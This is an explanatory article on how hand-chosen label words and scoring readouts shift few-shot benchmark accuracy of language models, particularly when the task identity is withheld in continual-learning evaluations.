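# How hand-chosen label words distort few-shot benchmark accuracy when the model is not told the task

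## What is a label mapping, and how does it enter a benchmark score?

A language model benchmark is a collection of tasks with known answers and a procedure for scoring a model's output. Many of these tasks are classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, whether one sentence follows from another, or which section of a newspaper an article belongs in. Their datasets usually record the right answer as a number. Because a language model takes text as input and produces text, somebody has to choose a word for each number before the model can be tested. The rule that assigns the words is a *label mapping* (much of the literature calls it a "verbalizer"), and the words are *label words*. People mostly write label mappings by hand, separately for each task. The choice of words can raise or lower the same model's accuracy, by amounts that differ between tasks. This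 problem gets worse when a single system must answer inputs from many tasks without being told which task each input comes from.

### What a classification dataset stores

*Catwalk* (Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software framework for running many models on many datasets, prints one stored item in full. The item comes from RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. It contains the sentences "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found Yet." and "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found.", a serial number, and the label 1. Nothing in the record explains that 1 means the second sentence does not follow from the first.

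Groeneveld and colleagues then show the same item in the forms that different models receive. In one, the model should produce the string "not_entailment". In another, it compares "True" with "False", and "False" is correct. A further version takes its wording from PromptSource, a collection of human-readable prompts, and offers "yes" and "no", where "no" is correct. These versions share the same two sentences and correct class, and differ only in the label words and the text around the sentences.

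The same class number can mean different things in different datasets. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019), which introduced the T5 model, shows the stored number and the replacement word for a sample item from each of its datasets. The number 1 becomes "acceptable" in CoLA (is this sentence well formed?), "equivalent" in MRPC (do these two sentences mean the same?), "not_entailment" in RTE and "contradiction" in CB, another inference task. So 1 is the affirmative answer in some datasets and something close to a "no" in others. A model that received only the digits would have to work out their meaning separately for each dataset.

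Let C be a task's set of classes, which is {0, 1} for RTE. A label mapping is a function v from C to strings, for example v(0) = "True" and v(1) = "False". Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, require v to be injective, meaning that no two classes share a label word. Otherwise, a shared word could not be converted back into a single class. This requirement applies only within a task, so "True" can appear in the mappings of two tasks with unrelated meanings.

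A classifier can also work without label words. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) describes the older method, which adds a small layer with random starting weights on top of the model before training. The layer has one row of weights per class, so classes are identified by row number and need no names. But the new layer starts with no information about the task, and a handful of examples provides little. With ten labelled examples, Schick and Schütze got 25.0% accuracy from ordinary training of this kind on AG's News, which has four classes, and 10.1% on Yahoo Questions, which has ten, both at chance level. Their own method, which uses label words, reached 87.5% and 63.8%.

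That method also used unlabelled texts and combined several models, so its results can't be attributed to the label words alone. Still, a pretrained model given label words and no further training averaged 69.5% on AG's News and 44.0% on Yahoo Questions. Such a model already associates "Sports" with reports of football matches, and using "Sports" as the label word draws on that association. Label words matter mainly in few-shot benchmarks. With 1,000 examples, the two approaches tied at 86.9% on AG's News, and *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) likewise notes that label words bring no advantage once labelled examples are plentiful.

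### Two ways of using a few examples

*Few-shot* means that a system gets only a few labelled examples of each task. In *in-context learning*, the prompt contains those examples, each followed by its label word, and ends with the new input; the model's weights don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used "few-shot" only for this procedure. Its prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the model's window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *few-shot fine-tuning*, the examples are training data, and the weights are updated. Schick and Schütze trained on as few as ten examples, adjusting the model so that the label word of the correct class became more probable relative to those of the other classes.

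The label mapping affects the model's prompt or training as well as how a program reads its answer. The label words are part of the prompt in in-context learning, where they can influence how the model treats the new input, and they are the training targets in fine-tuning.

### From prompt to accuracy figure

The *template* is the fixed text that turns an input into a prompt. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* gives an example for inference tasks, in which the first sentence is followed by "Question:", the second sentence, and "Yes or No?". T(x) is the prompt that the template makes from an input x. Given T(x), the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *readout* is the procedure that turns these probabilities into a class, and two kinds are common.

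One kind compares probabilities. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, set out the calculation. The probability of a label word made of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying:

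log P(v(c) | T(x)) = log P(w₁ | T(x)) + log P(w₂ | T(x), w₁) + …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of v(c). The predicted class ŷ is the class c with the highest sum.

A sum of log-probabilities favours short strings because each extra token lowers it. For example, a label word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a product of 0.2, so it scores below a single-token word with probability 0.3. Averaged per token (a geometric mean), the two-token word scores about 0.45 and ranks higher. Biderman and colleagues list division by the number of tokens and by the number of bytes among the usual corrections. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, divide by the number of characters. Both papers also describe subtracting the log-probability that the string has without the question, so that a word doesn't score higher just because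 it is common. Brown and colleagues used the per-token version for most tasks and corrected for the unconditional probability on three datasets where that scored better on development data.

Accuracy is then the share of test items for which ŷ equals the stored class. Qian and colleagues point out that each item contributes either 0 or 1. Even a small shift in probability can therefore change the score if it changes ŷ, but a shift of any size has no effect if ŷ stays the same.

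The choice of label words can change a model's prediction. In an invented example, a model reads a prompt and assigns next-token probabilities of 0.20 to "yes", 0.10 to "no", 0.02 to "true" and 0.05 to "false". Each word is a single token, so length doesn't affect the comparison.

| Label mapping | Word for the positive class | Word for the negative class | Class returned | Winner's share of the two probabilities |
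|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 0.20 | 0.10 | positive | 67% |
| true/false | 0.02 | 0.05 | negative | 71% |

The model, the prompt and the input are identical in both rows. If the stored class is positive, the prediction is scored as correct under the yes/no mapping and wrong under the true/false mapping. The last column comes from rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one, which is in effect what Schick and Schütze do when they convert label-word scores into class probabilities. After rescaling, the true/false prediction looks slightly more confident than the yes/no prediction, although it is based on only 7% of the model's total probability, compared with 30% for yes/no.

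Across a test set, such flips correct some answers and spoil others. If new label words correct 60 answers out of 1,000 and spoil 40, accuracy rises by only two points even though 100 answers have changed. The example holds the prompt fixed, but in practice people tend to change the template and label words together. In the RTE item above, one version of the prompt ends in "True or False?" and another asks for yes or no. Comparing two such versions cannot isolate the effect of the label words.

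The other kind of readout lets the model write text and then searches it for a label word. Suppose that in the invented example "yes" is the most probable of all tokens and the program always takes the most probable one, so the model writes "yes". That is the positive class under the yes/no mapping, but it matches no label word under the true/false mapping, so the item has no predicted class. Raffel and colleagues counted any output that matched no label word as wrong, with "hamburger" as their example, and reported that their trained models never produced one. Those models had trained at length on the label words, and every input began with a prefix that identified the task.

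Matching can also go wrong when a model gives the right answer in a form that the program does not recognise. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to one stored set of answers to GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. These answers are numbers rather than label words, but the program still has to decide from the text whether each one is correct. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found that a model scored 0.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark when its output had to equal the answer exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the answer.

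*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) prefers comparing probabilities because a rigid matching rule can miss a correct choice inside a sentence such as "The correct answer is (c)", whereas scoring the options directly requires no extraction. But the probabilities are read at a particular position in the text, and the answer may not belong there. Verma scored the answer letters at the first position after a chat-style prompt and got 21.10% on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The same model scored 77.20% when it wrote its answer out. The gap was 12.6 points for a second model and 1.6 for a third.

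Berriche and colleagues compared the two readouts on one multiple-choice benchmark and also found that neither consistently gave higher scores. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by generated text. These are extreme cases, and the median gap among the affected models was 2.8 points. In practice, researchers often have to score generated text because many commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues observe. They consider probability comparison especially useful for small models and for models without instruction training, which may rank options sensibly without being able to write a usable answer.

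Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark score as the end of a chain: dataset, prompt, inference, extraction and scoring, and aggregation. The label mapping enters at the prompt, wherever instructions or worked examples contain the label words, and again at scoring, where a program uses those words to recover a class from the output. A report that gives only the model and the dataset omits both the prompt and the scoring method.

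### Where hand-chosen label words come from

Raffel and colleagues wanted to use one model and one training objective for translation, summarisation and classification, so every answer had to be text. For classification, the model learned to produce a word for the class. Many of these words look like the dataset's own class names, including the underscores. Some fit the task poorly. For example, COPA asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third, but in the printed example the stored label 1 becomes "True", which describes neither option.

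Schick and Schütze thought this style of input and output unsuitable for few-shot learning because it only loosely resembles natural language. They introduced the terms *pattern*, for a template with one blank, and *verbalizer*, for a function that gives each class a single word to fill the blank. For restaurant reviews rated one to five stars, one of their patterns is "It was ___" followed by the review, and the words are "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". They acknowledged that it is hard to tell which pairs of pattern and verbalizer work well without a large set of labelled development examples. They therefore wrote several pairs that made intuitive sense, trained a model on each and combined the results. Later in 2020, *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* proposed using a program to find the words.

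Brown and colleagues applied the idea to in-context learning. For two-class tasks they gave the options "more semantically meaningful names", such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1, and compared the options' probabilities as in a multiple-choice question. (Other multiple-choice tasks have whole phrases or letters as options, which raise separate problems.) The names varied with the task. RTE got "True" and "False", CB got "true", "false" and "neither", and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, got "yes" and "no". WiC asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and its negative answer is "no" in the GPT-3 paper but "False" in the T5 paper.

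## What changes when the model is not told which task an input belongs to?

Each task has its own label mapping, so only someone who knows the task can turn a word such as "true" back into a class. Most benchmarks run one dataset at a time, so the evaluator knows that every input in the current batch comes from, say, RTE. An input's *task identity* is the task or dataset it comes from, and outside a benchmark it is often unknown. *Scalable Language Model with Generalized Continual Learning* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer service chatbot, whose users cannot supply it.

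Research on this problem comes mostly from *continual learning*, in which a model trains on a sequence of tasks and is then tested on all of them. *Rehearsal-Free Modular and Compositional Continual Learning for Language Models* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of testing such a model. In *task-incremental* testing, the model receives the task identity with each test input. In *class-incremental* testing, it receives the task identity during training but not during the test. In both settings, each task has its own classes. When tasks share their classes and differ only in their inputs, as with sentiment in twelve African languages, the setting is *domain-incremental*.

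Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *GRID*, use the term *task-agnostic inference* for answering without being told which task an input belongs to. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models*, apply the idea to images. Their model learns ten datasets in turn, including cars, flowers and aircraft, and then picks each answer from the combined list of all their classes. No two of these datasets share a class, so every answer on the list has one meaning. This is not guaranteed in text benchmarks. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) also removes task boundaries from training, so the data arrive as one unmarked stream, whereas Tiwari and colleagues still use those boundaries in training.

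### What the evaluator supplies when the task is known

An evaluator who knows the task can load the right prompt, parameters and list of answers. In *Progressive Prompts*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) train a *soft prompt* for each task, a short series of vectors placed before the input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. An input x from task k reaches the model as [P_k, …, P_1, x], where P_k is the soft prompt for task k. Later training doesn't change these prompts, so the model can't forget task k as long as the evaluator knows to add prompts only up to P_k.

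Without the task identity, the evaluator doesn't know which prompt to stop at, so the task-agnostic version that Tiwari and colleagues define gives every input the whole pool of prompts. An input from the first of fifteen tasks can then come after fourteen prompts trained to produce other tasks' label words.

Knowing the task also limits the possible answers. For BERT, an older model that classifies text without generating any, Razdaibiedina and colleagues train a separate output layer per task. Loading a task's layer rules out every class from the other tasks. Comparing the probabilities of label words has the same effect in a model that generates text, because the program ranks only the words on a list, and choosing that list requires knowing the task. An evaluation can therefore hide the task from the model and still use it to determine the model's answer.

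The input text may also reveal the task. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* uses prefixes such as "cola sentence:" or "mnli hypothesis:". *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) puts a definition of the task and a list of permitted outputs into every prompt. A model tested this way may need no separate task identifier, but the prompt gives it more information than an identifier would. Two papers can therefore both report results "without task ID" even though their models receive very different amounts of information about the task.

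### The usual task sequences

Most of this work uses the same text-classification datasets. The shorter benchmark uses five: AG News (4 news topics), Amazon and Yelp reviews (5 sentiment classes each), DBpedia (14 kinds of Wikipedia article) and Yahoo Answers (10 question topics). Experiments with T5 leave out Yelp and train the model on the other four in three different orders.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues extended the sequence to fifteen tasks. They added three inference tasks (MNLI, RTE and CB), two more sentiment tasks (SST-2 and IMDB), QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same), WiC, COPA, BoolQ and MultiRC (reading comprehension). The 2026 work on task-free training still uses both the four-task and the fifteen-task sequence.

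Whether these experiments are few-shot depends on the version. Peng et al.'s version is few-shot by any ordinary standard. They train T5 on 16 examples per class (64 in total for AG News and 224 for DBpedia) and use another 16 per class for validation. Razdaibiedina et al. and Wang et al. describe the four-task setting as 16 examples per *task*, which would be barely one per class for DBpedia. All three papers follow the same earlier protocol, so at least one description is probably a mistake.

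For the fifteen tasks, Razdaibiedina and colleagues use 20, 200 or 1,000 training examples per class. Only the 20-example version is few-shot, and even there they describe holding out 500 labelled examples per class to decide when to stop training. Tiwari and colleagues train on 1,000 examples per class, which is not few-shot, so the wrong label words they show come from models trained on many examples with the right ones.

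### Which tasks share their words

The appendix to *Progressive Prompts* lists datasets, metrics and task orders, but no label words. The main text says only that 0 and 1 "could be encoded" as "True" and "False". Other papers print some of the words:

| Task | What the model decides | Label words shown | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes? | true, false | Tiwari and colleagues |
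| COPA, older mapping | Which of two sentences is the cause or effect? | false (first), true (second) | Tiwari and colleagues, for Progressive Prompts |
| COPA, newer mapping | The same | choice1, choice2 | Tiwari and colleagues, for their own method |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | not_entailment (class 1) | *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* |
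| MNLI | The same, with three classes | contradiction (class 2) | *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* |
| MMLU | Which option answers the question? | a letter, such as D | Peng and colleagues |
| Finance news | Is the sentiment good or bad? | negative, neutral, positive | Peng and colleagues |

BoolQ and the older COPA mapping share "true" and "false". The T5 mapping for WiC also uses "False", and the GPT-3 mapping for RTE uses both words. The newer COPA mapping and MMLU use choice indices instead.

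In BoolQ, "true" means yes, while in the older COPA mapping it means "the second sentence". One COPA item printed by Tiwari and colleagues asks why a man lost a competition. The correct answer, that somebody sabotaged it, is listed first, so the model must answer "false".

Sharing a word does no harm when it means the same thing in both tasks. *Continual learning via probabilistic exchangeable sequence modelling* (2025) makes use of this. The method estimates how likely an input x is to belong to each task t by asking how well that task's earlier data predict it. If all tasks have the same labels, it can then average over the tasks:

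P(y | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) · P(y | x, t)

Here y is a label, such as "healthy" or "unhealthy" for patients at different hospitals. The sum makes sense because "healthy" means the same at each hospital. Adding the probability that a BoolQ answer is "true" to the probability that a COPA answer is "true" would give a meaningless number.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Incremental Continual Learning with Adaptive Classification Criterion* (2023) avoids the problem by selecting dissimilar tasks with no overlapping labels. The experiment is cleaner as a result, but it can't show what effect shared labels would have.

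Shared label words can also raise a benchmark score, because the scoring program has a record of which dataset each item came from, even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model treats 20 out of 100 COPA items as BoolQ items and answers "true" or "false" roughly at random. About 10 of those answers will match the stored class by chance under the older COPA mapping, but none will under the "choice1" mapping. The score therefore differs by about 10 points, even though the model confused the same 20 items.

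Choice indices and bare numbers pose a different problem because they don't describe the task. Tiwari and colleagues call labels such as 0 and 1, or "choice1" and "choice2", ambiguous when the task is unknown. "Choice1" could belong to any multiple-choice task, while "contradiction" at least suggests a comparison between two statements. If only one task in the sequence uses "choice1", it can't be confused with another task's answer, but a second multiple-choice task would remove that advantage.

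### How a correct decision gets marked wrong

*Label drift* occurs when a model outputs label words that belong to another task or to no task. Tiwari and colleagues show several examples from Progressive Prompts run without the task identity. The model output "True" for one MNLI item labeled "entailment" and "4.0" for another. It output "Fal" for a BoolQ item labeled "false".

Exact matching marks "Fal", "True" and "4.0" all wrong. "Fal" looks like the correct answer cut short. "True" may well be the correct decision in another task's label words, since GPT-3's mapping for RTE uses "True" for entailment. "4.0" can't be interpreted as a decision about entailment. These examples are only illustrations, however, and some of the inputs printed under BoolQ are plain statements, which is odd for a dataset of questions.

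An invented example shows how much this can matter. A test has 100 items and permits only the words "entailment" and "not_entailment". The model decides 80 items correctly, but it writes 24 of those decisions as "True" or "False", which it learned from another task.

| Decision | In the task's own words | In another task's words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

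The model scores 56% under exact matching. It would score 80% if the scoring program also accepted "True" for "entailment" and "False" for "not_entailment", but that translation is itself a manual label mapping, and it could give a model undeserved credit for writing "True" by default. A model that always used the permitted labels but made only 56 correct decisions would also score 56% under exact matching. Reporting how many answers fall outside the permitted list, 30 in this case, would help to tell the two models apart.

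Researchers seldom report that number for real experiments, but some scores are so low that wrong label words are the most likely explanation. When Razdaibiedina and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on fifteen tasks in sequence, without any protection against forgetting, its final average was between 7.4% and 9.7%, depending on the amount of data. A model that had forgotten every task but still used the right label words should score roughly 35% by guessing among each task's permitted answers. BERT, whose separate output layers rule out other tasks' labels, averaged between 31% and 42% after the same kind of training. The two models differ in other ways too, but T5's below-chance scores are hard to explain by lost knowledge alone.

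Tiwari and colleagues report a similar result with little training data. With 20 examples per class, accuracy was 52.0% on DBpedia and exactly zero on both Amazon and AG News. Guessing would get a quarter of the AG News items right, so the model probably wasn't producing the label words at all. With 1,000 examples per class, it scored 89.0% on AG News. Short training may partly explain the zeros. The standard setting for T5 in *GRID* is 10 passes through the data, while Razdaibiedina and colleagues used 300 passes when they had 20 examples per class.

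### How much accuracy depends on knowing the task

Peng and colleagues built a system that works out which task an input resembles. For each task, it stores small changes to the model's weights and vectors that represent typical inputs. When a new input arrives, the system finds the nearest stored vectors and applies a weighted average of the corresponding changes. Across five datasets, most of the retrieved vectors came from the right task for an average of 96.1% of inputs, and for 86.3% on Yahoo Answers.

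With BERT, this system averaged 79.1% without the task identity and 80.0% with it. The small gap suggests that a system can often infer the task from the input. The BERT results provide little evidence about label words, because Peng and colleagues convert classes into words only for T5 and LLaMA 2. For those models, the program compares only the first generated word with the correct label. It can therefore accept "positive, because profits rose", but it rejects "The answer is positive" and "True" in place of "entailment". Under this rule, T5 averaged 73.1% on the four-task sequence without the task identity.

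The LLaMA 2 experiment shows label drift more directly. The model learned to classify the sentiment of financial news, then to answer MMLU questions with a letter, and finally to give medical advice in full sentences. Peng and colleagues gave zero to answers that did not fit the task. After ordinary fine-tuning in this order, the model scored 18.0% on sentiment, where guessing would give 33%, and 25.5% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. In the reverse order, it scored 13.6% on MMLU, and its medical advice, which it had learned first, scored 1.6 out of 100 for similarity to the reference answers. Peng and colleagues observe that such a model can only answer in the format of the last task it learned. Their own system scored 89.0% on sentiment and 72.4% on MMLU in the first order. The sentiment prompt listed "negative", "neutral" and "positive" as the possible answers, but this was apparently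 not enough to make the fine-tuned model use them.

Wang and colleagues found a larger cost with T5. Their method, which combines task-specific modules according to how well each matches the input, averaged 75.9% with the task identity and 56.8% without it. The loss depended heavily on the order of training:

| Dataset, in order of training | With task identity | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 98.3% | 40.9% |
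| Amazon | 47.9% | 11.3% |
| Yahoo Answers | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| AG News | 85.3% | 84.8% |

Accuracy fell most on the two tasks learned first. Accuracy on Amazon was 11.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, which again suggests that the model gave answers from outside the list. When DBpedia was learned last, its accuracy without the task identity was 95.8%.

With BERT, the same method's accuracy fell only about five points, from 79.4% to 74.1%. BERT can't output a word that isn't a label, but it also had 115,000 training examples per task, so its smaller loss can't be attributed to the readout alone. Some of that loss may be a labelling effect. In one task order, accuracy on Amazon fell from 61.7% to 39.1%, while Yelp lost less than two points. Both datasets use five sentiment classes, but Wang and colleagues treat the two sets of classes as separate. If the model gives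 an Amazon review the right rating but chooses the Yelp class for it, the answer can still count as wrong.

Not knowing the task also affects in-context learning, where the evaluator normally chooses worked examples from the same dataset as the question. In *Generalizable Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Mixed-task Scenarios with Large Language Models*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffled questions from ten reasoning datasets and tested a sample of 100. The worked examples included reasoning as well as answers. Accuracy was 78.0% with examples from the question's own dataset, 66.0% with no examples, 27.0% with a fixed set from a single dataset, and 19.0% with a fixed set from mixed datasets. Changing the examples for each question without matching them to the task gave 26.0% or 20.0%.

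These results date from the time of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and they reflect more than label words, because the examples also demonstrate a way of reasoning. The pilot had 100 questions, so the 12-point gap between 78.0% and 66.0% is uncertain, but chance can't explain the fall to 19.0%. Zou and colleagues then had a program find the most similar stored question and use examples of that type. This averaged 82.3% over the full datasets, compared with 81.4% for hand-written examples from the known dataset. But a fixed prompt with one example of each type averaged 80.7% in that larger test, which is hard to reconcile with the pilot's 19.0%, so the pilot is weak evidence that mixing examples is itself harmful.

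## How far does accuracy move when only the label words change?

In published experiments, changing only the label words shifts accuracy by anywhere from about one point to more than 40. Much of that range depends on whether the new words differ from the old ones or contradict them. Replacing "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B" gives what we call a different mapping. If we instead keep "yes" and "no" but use "no" for the affirmative class, the mapping is reversed (for classes 0 and 1, v′(0) = v(1) and v′(1) = v(0)). Reversed mappings show how strongly a word's everyday meaning affects a model, but they are a poor guide to how much published scores vary, because benchmark writers often choose different words and few would reverse "yes" and "no" on purpose.

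### Six mappings for one task

In *SALSA*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken (2025) tested both kinds of change on RTE, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The prompt contained the two sentences, the question of whether the second followed from the first, and a key showing which symbol stood for which class. They scored answers by comparing only the probabilities of the two permitted symbols, so any other output could not affect the score. They measured accuracy before fine-tuning, with no worked examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning on about 2,400 items.

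| Symbol for "entailment" | Symbol for "not entailment" | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.6% | 95.1% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 89.1% | 94.4% | 5.3 |
| A | B | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 |
| B | A | 90.2% | 94.2% | 4.0 |
| Y | N | 85.5% | 95.4% | 9.9 |
| N | Y | 44.7% | 94.0% | 49.3 |

Before fine-tuning, swapping the digits lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and swapping the letters A and B lowered it by 1.1. The evaluation set has only about 300 items, so each of these drops is three or four answers and could easily be chance. Swapping Y and N lowered accuracy by 40.8 points, well over 100 answers, even though the prompt stated the swapped mapping.

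Accuracy alone doesn't show why the model scored 44.7%. If it had ignored the stated mapping and used Y for every pair it judged to be an entailment, it would have scored about 14.5%, which is 100% minus the earlier 85.5%. If it had followed the mapping as well as before, it would have stayed near 85.5%. It may have followed the mapping on only some items, or it may have favoured one letter throughout, which gives about 50% when the classes are roughly equal in size.

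Without the reversed Y/N mapping, accuracy before fine-tuning varies by 5.8 points across the other five mappings, and Y/N scores lowest. Berdichevsky and colleagues had expected Y to help because it suggests "yes", so someone choosing labels by intuition might well have picked the worst of the five.

After fine-tuning, all six mappings scored within 1.4 points of each other. Some of that spread is probably noise, since the paper reports a fine-tuned score of 94.2% in its main results and 95.1% in the mapping test, with the same untrained score of 90.6% in both.

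Label words can therefore distort a comparison between prompting and fine-tuning, because they affect the prompted score much more than the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning appears to add 3.2 points with A and B but 9.9 with Y and N, although the two fine-tuned models differ by less than a point. Nearly all of the extra gain with Y and N comes from a lower score before fine-tuning. This is only indirect evidence about few-shot comparisons, because the prompted model saw no examples and the fine-tuned models were trained on 2,400. A model fine-tuned on 20 examples might keep more of its original bias toward certain words.

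Fine-tuning does not always remove the sensitivity either. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares three output formats for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. On one dataset, F1 was 0.753 with single letters, 0.785 with full label names and 0.850 with a list in JSON, a machine-readable notation. On a second dataset, where a text can have several labels, the scores were 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838.

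Here the model wrote its answer as text, and a strict matching rule was used to extract the label. Many of the low scores on the second dataset came from answers that the rule couldn't parse. Of these comparisons, the one between letters and full names comes closest to changing only the label words. It moved F1 by only about 0.03 and 0.015, with one training run per format.

### "True or False" against "Yes or No"

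Both of these pairs are natural ways to ask for a judgement, so a benchmark's author might swap them without much thought. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, tested GPT-3.5 on 300 GSM8K problems. Each prompt proposed an answer for the model to judge and included no worked examples. Some prompts put the proposal as a question ("Is the answer …?") and others as a statement ("The answer of the question is …"). Some also told the model to solve the problem before choosing.

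| Prompt | "True or False" | "Yes or No" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 75.67% | 49.00% | −26.67 |
| Question, solve first | 80.33% | 80.00% | −0.33 |
| Statement | 77.00% | 62.00% | −15.00 |
| Statement, solve first | 82.33% | 87.67% | +5.34 |

The paper's text describes significant drops in every row except the second, but the numbers in the last row show a rise.

The proposed answer was correct in all of these items, so the right response was always "True" or "Yes". GPT-3.5 could therefore have lost 26.67 points only by becoming more likely to answer "No". When the proposed answers were wrong, the question prompt with "True or False" scored 96.67%, so it would have scored 86.2% on a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Song and colleagues do not report a score for "Yes or No" on wrong answers. If it was between 96.67% and 100%, "Yes or No" would have scored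 between 72.8% and 74.5% on the mixed test. The loss would then be between 11.7 and 13.3 points, which is still large but about half of 26.67.

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a change of words can shift the balance between positive and negative answers. It tests LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and keeps the picture and question fixed. The measure is the margin between the affirmative word v₊ and the negative word v₋:

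m = log P(v₊ | I, Q, C) − log P(v₋ | I, Q, C)

On POPE, a test of whether objects appear in pictures, adding irrelevant text lowered the margin, which is positive when the answer is affirmative, with the labels "Yes" and "No" but raised it with "True" and "False". Using "True" and "False" also produced substantially more affirmative answers. GPT-3.5 likewise gave "True" more readily than "Yes".

Models can also favour different labels from the same pair. On the GSM8K questions, Gemma 7B scored 98.33% when "True" was correct and 10.00% when "False" was, while GPT-3.5 did better when "False" was correct. A test with more true items than false ones would favour Gemma for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic.

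Song and colleagues noticed that models tended to pick "true" or "false" before doing any working. A model that does the working first can compare its result with the proposal, so a preference for one word has less effect on its answer. This probably explains why the gap almost closed in the second row. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when they ran the tests in late 2024, and current models often reason before they answer, so the solve-first rows probably represent current models better. But a benchmark that scores the first word after the prompt doesn't let a model write out any working before it answers.

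The wording of a single option can also matter. In five-option questions where the last option was always correct, GPT-3.5 scored 16.67% when that option was "Something else" and 32.33% when it was "None of the above". With eleven options, the scores differed by less than a percentage point.

### When the prompt contains worked examples

Worked examples show which label goes with which kind of text, so a model could in principle learn from them that "illicit" means harmless. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, tested this with Mistral-7B on posts and search-engine texts that may advertise illegal goods or services. They compared the original labels ("benign" and "illicit") with the same two words swapped and with abstract symbols such as 0/1 or A/B.

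With two classes and fewer than 16 examples, the original words did best, and the inverted and abstract labels did poorly. From 32 examples onward, all three did about equally well, though the inverted and abstract labels were sometimes slightly ahead. But with 13 classes, class names such as "gambling" stayed well ahead of abstract symbols regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not print the scores.

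They suggest, plausibly, that many classes make an arbitrary mapping harder to learn. But the two tasks also differ in how many examples each class gets. With 32 examples, two classes get about 16 each, while 13 classes get only two or three. Matching the two-class figure would take 208 examples. The experiment therefore can't show whether meaningful names would keep their advantage if every class had enough examples. This distinction may not matter much for few-shot benchmarks, because examples are scarce by definition and a prompt has limited room.

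Labels helped even when they carried little meaning. Given 32 examples with the labels removed, the model did worse than with no examples, and it flagged far more harmless texts as illicit.

Some small models shown inverted labels seem to follow neither the original nor the inverted meaning consistently. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models that had seen inverted sentiment labels gave the inverted answer for 51.6% of IMDB reviews and 52.6% of SST-2 sentences, which is close to chance on a two-class task. The paper also stresses that no answer agreed with both the true label and the inverted one, but this was impossible because the two always differ.

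### Some models are much more sensitive than others

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, used a task where the words should make no difference. The prompt lists 54 combinations of outcomes with the number of times each occurred, and the model has to name the most frequent one, which is essentially finding the largest number in a list. They replaced the names of the outcomes with words from ten categories, including fruits, US states, car brands and neurology terms.

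GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was about the same in every category. Accuracy varied moderately for Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-parameter model from the RTE experiment, and dropped sharply in some categories for Qwen2.5-7B. These words named outcomes rather than classes, so the result applies to label mappings only by analogy.

The models also had different baseline accuracy. With plain letters as names, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96% and Llama 97%, but Qwen only 65%. A model that does poorly on the task probably has more near-ties between answers that a change of words could reverse. Pournemat and colleagues also found that accuracy could shift when they kept the words and counts the same and changed only which count went with which outcome.

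Training can also reduce sensitivity to label wording, though perhaps not for every kind of label. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) reports gains on unfamiliar ordinary words but none on abbreviations or codes.

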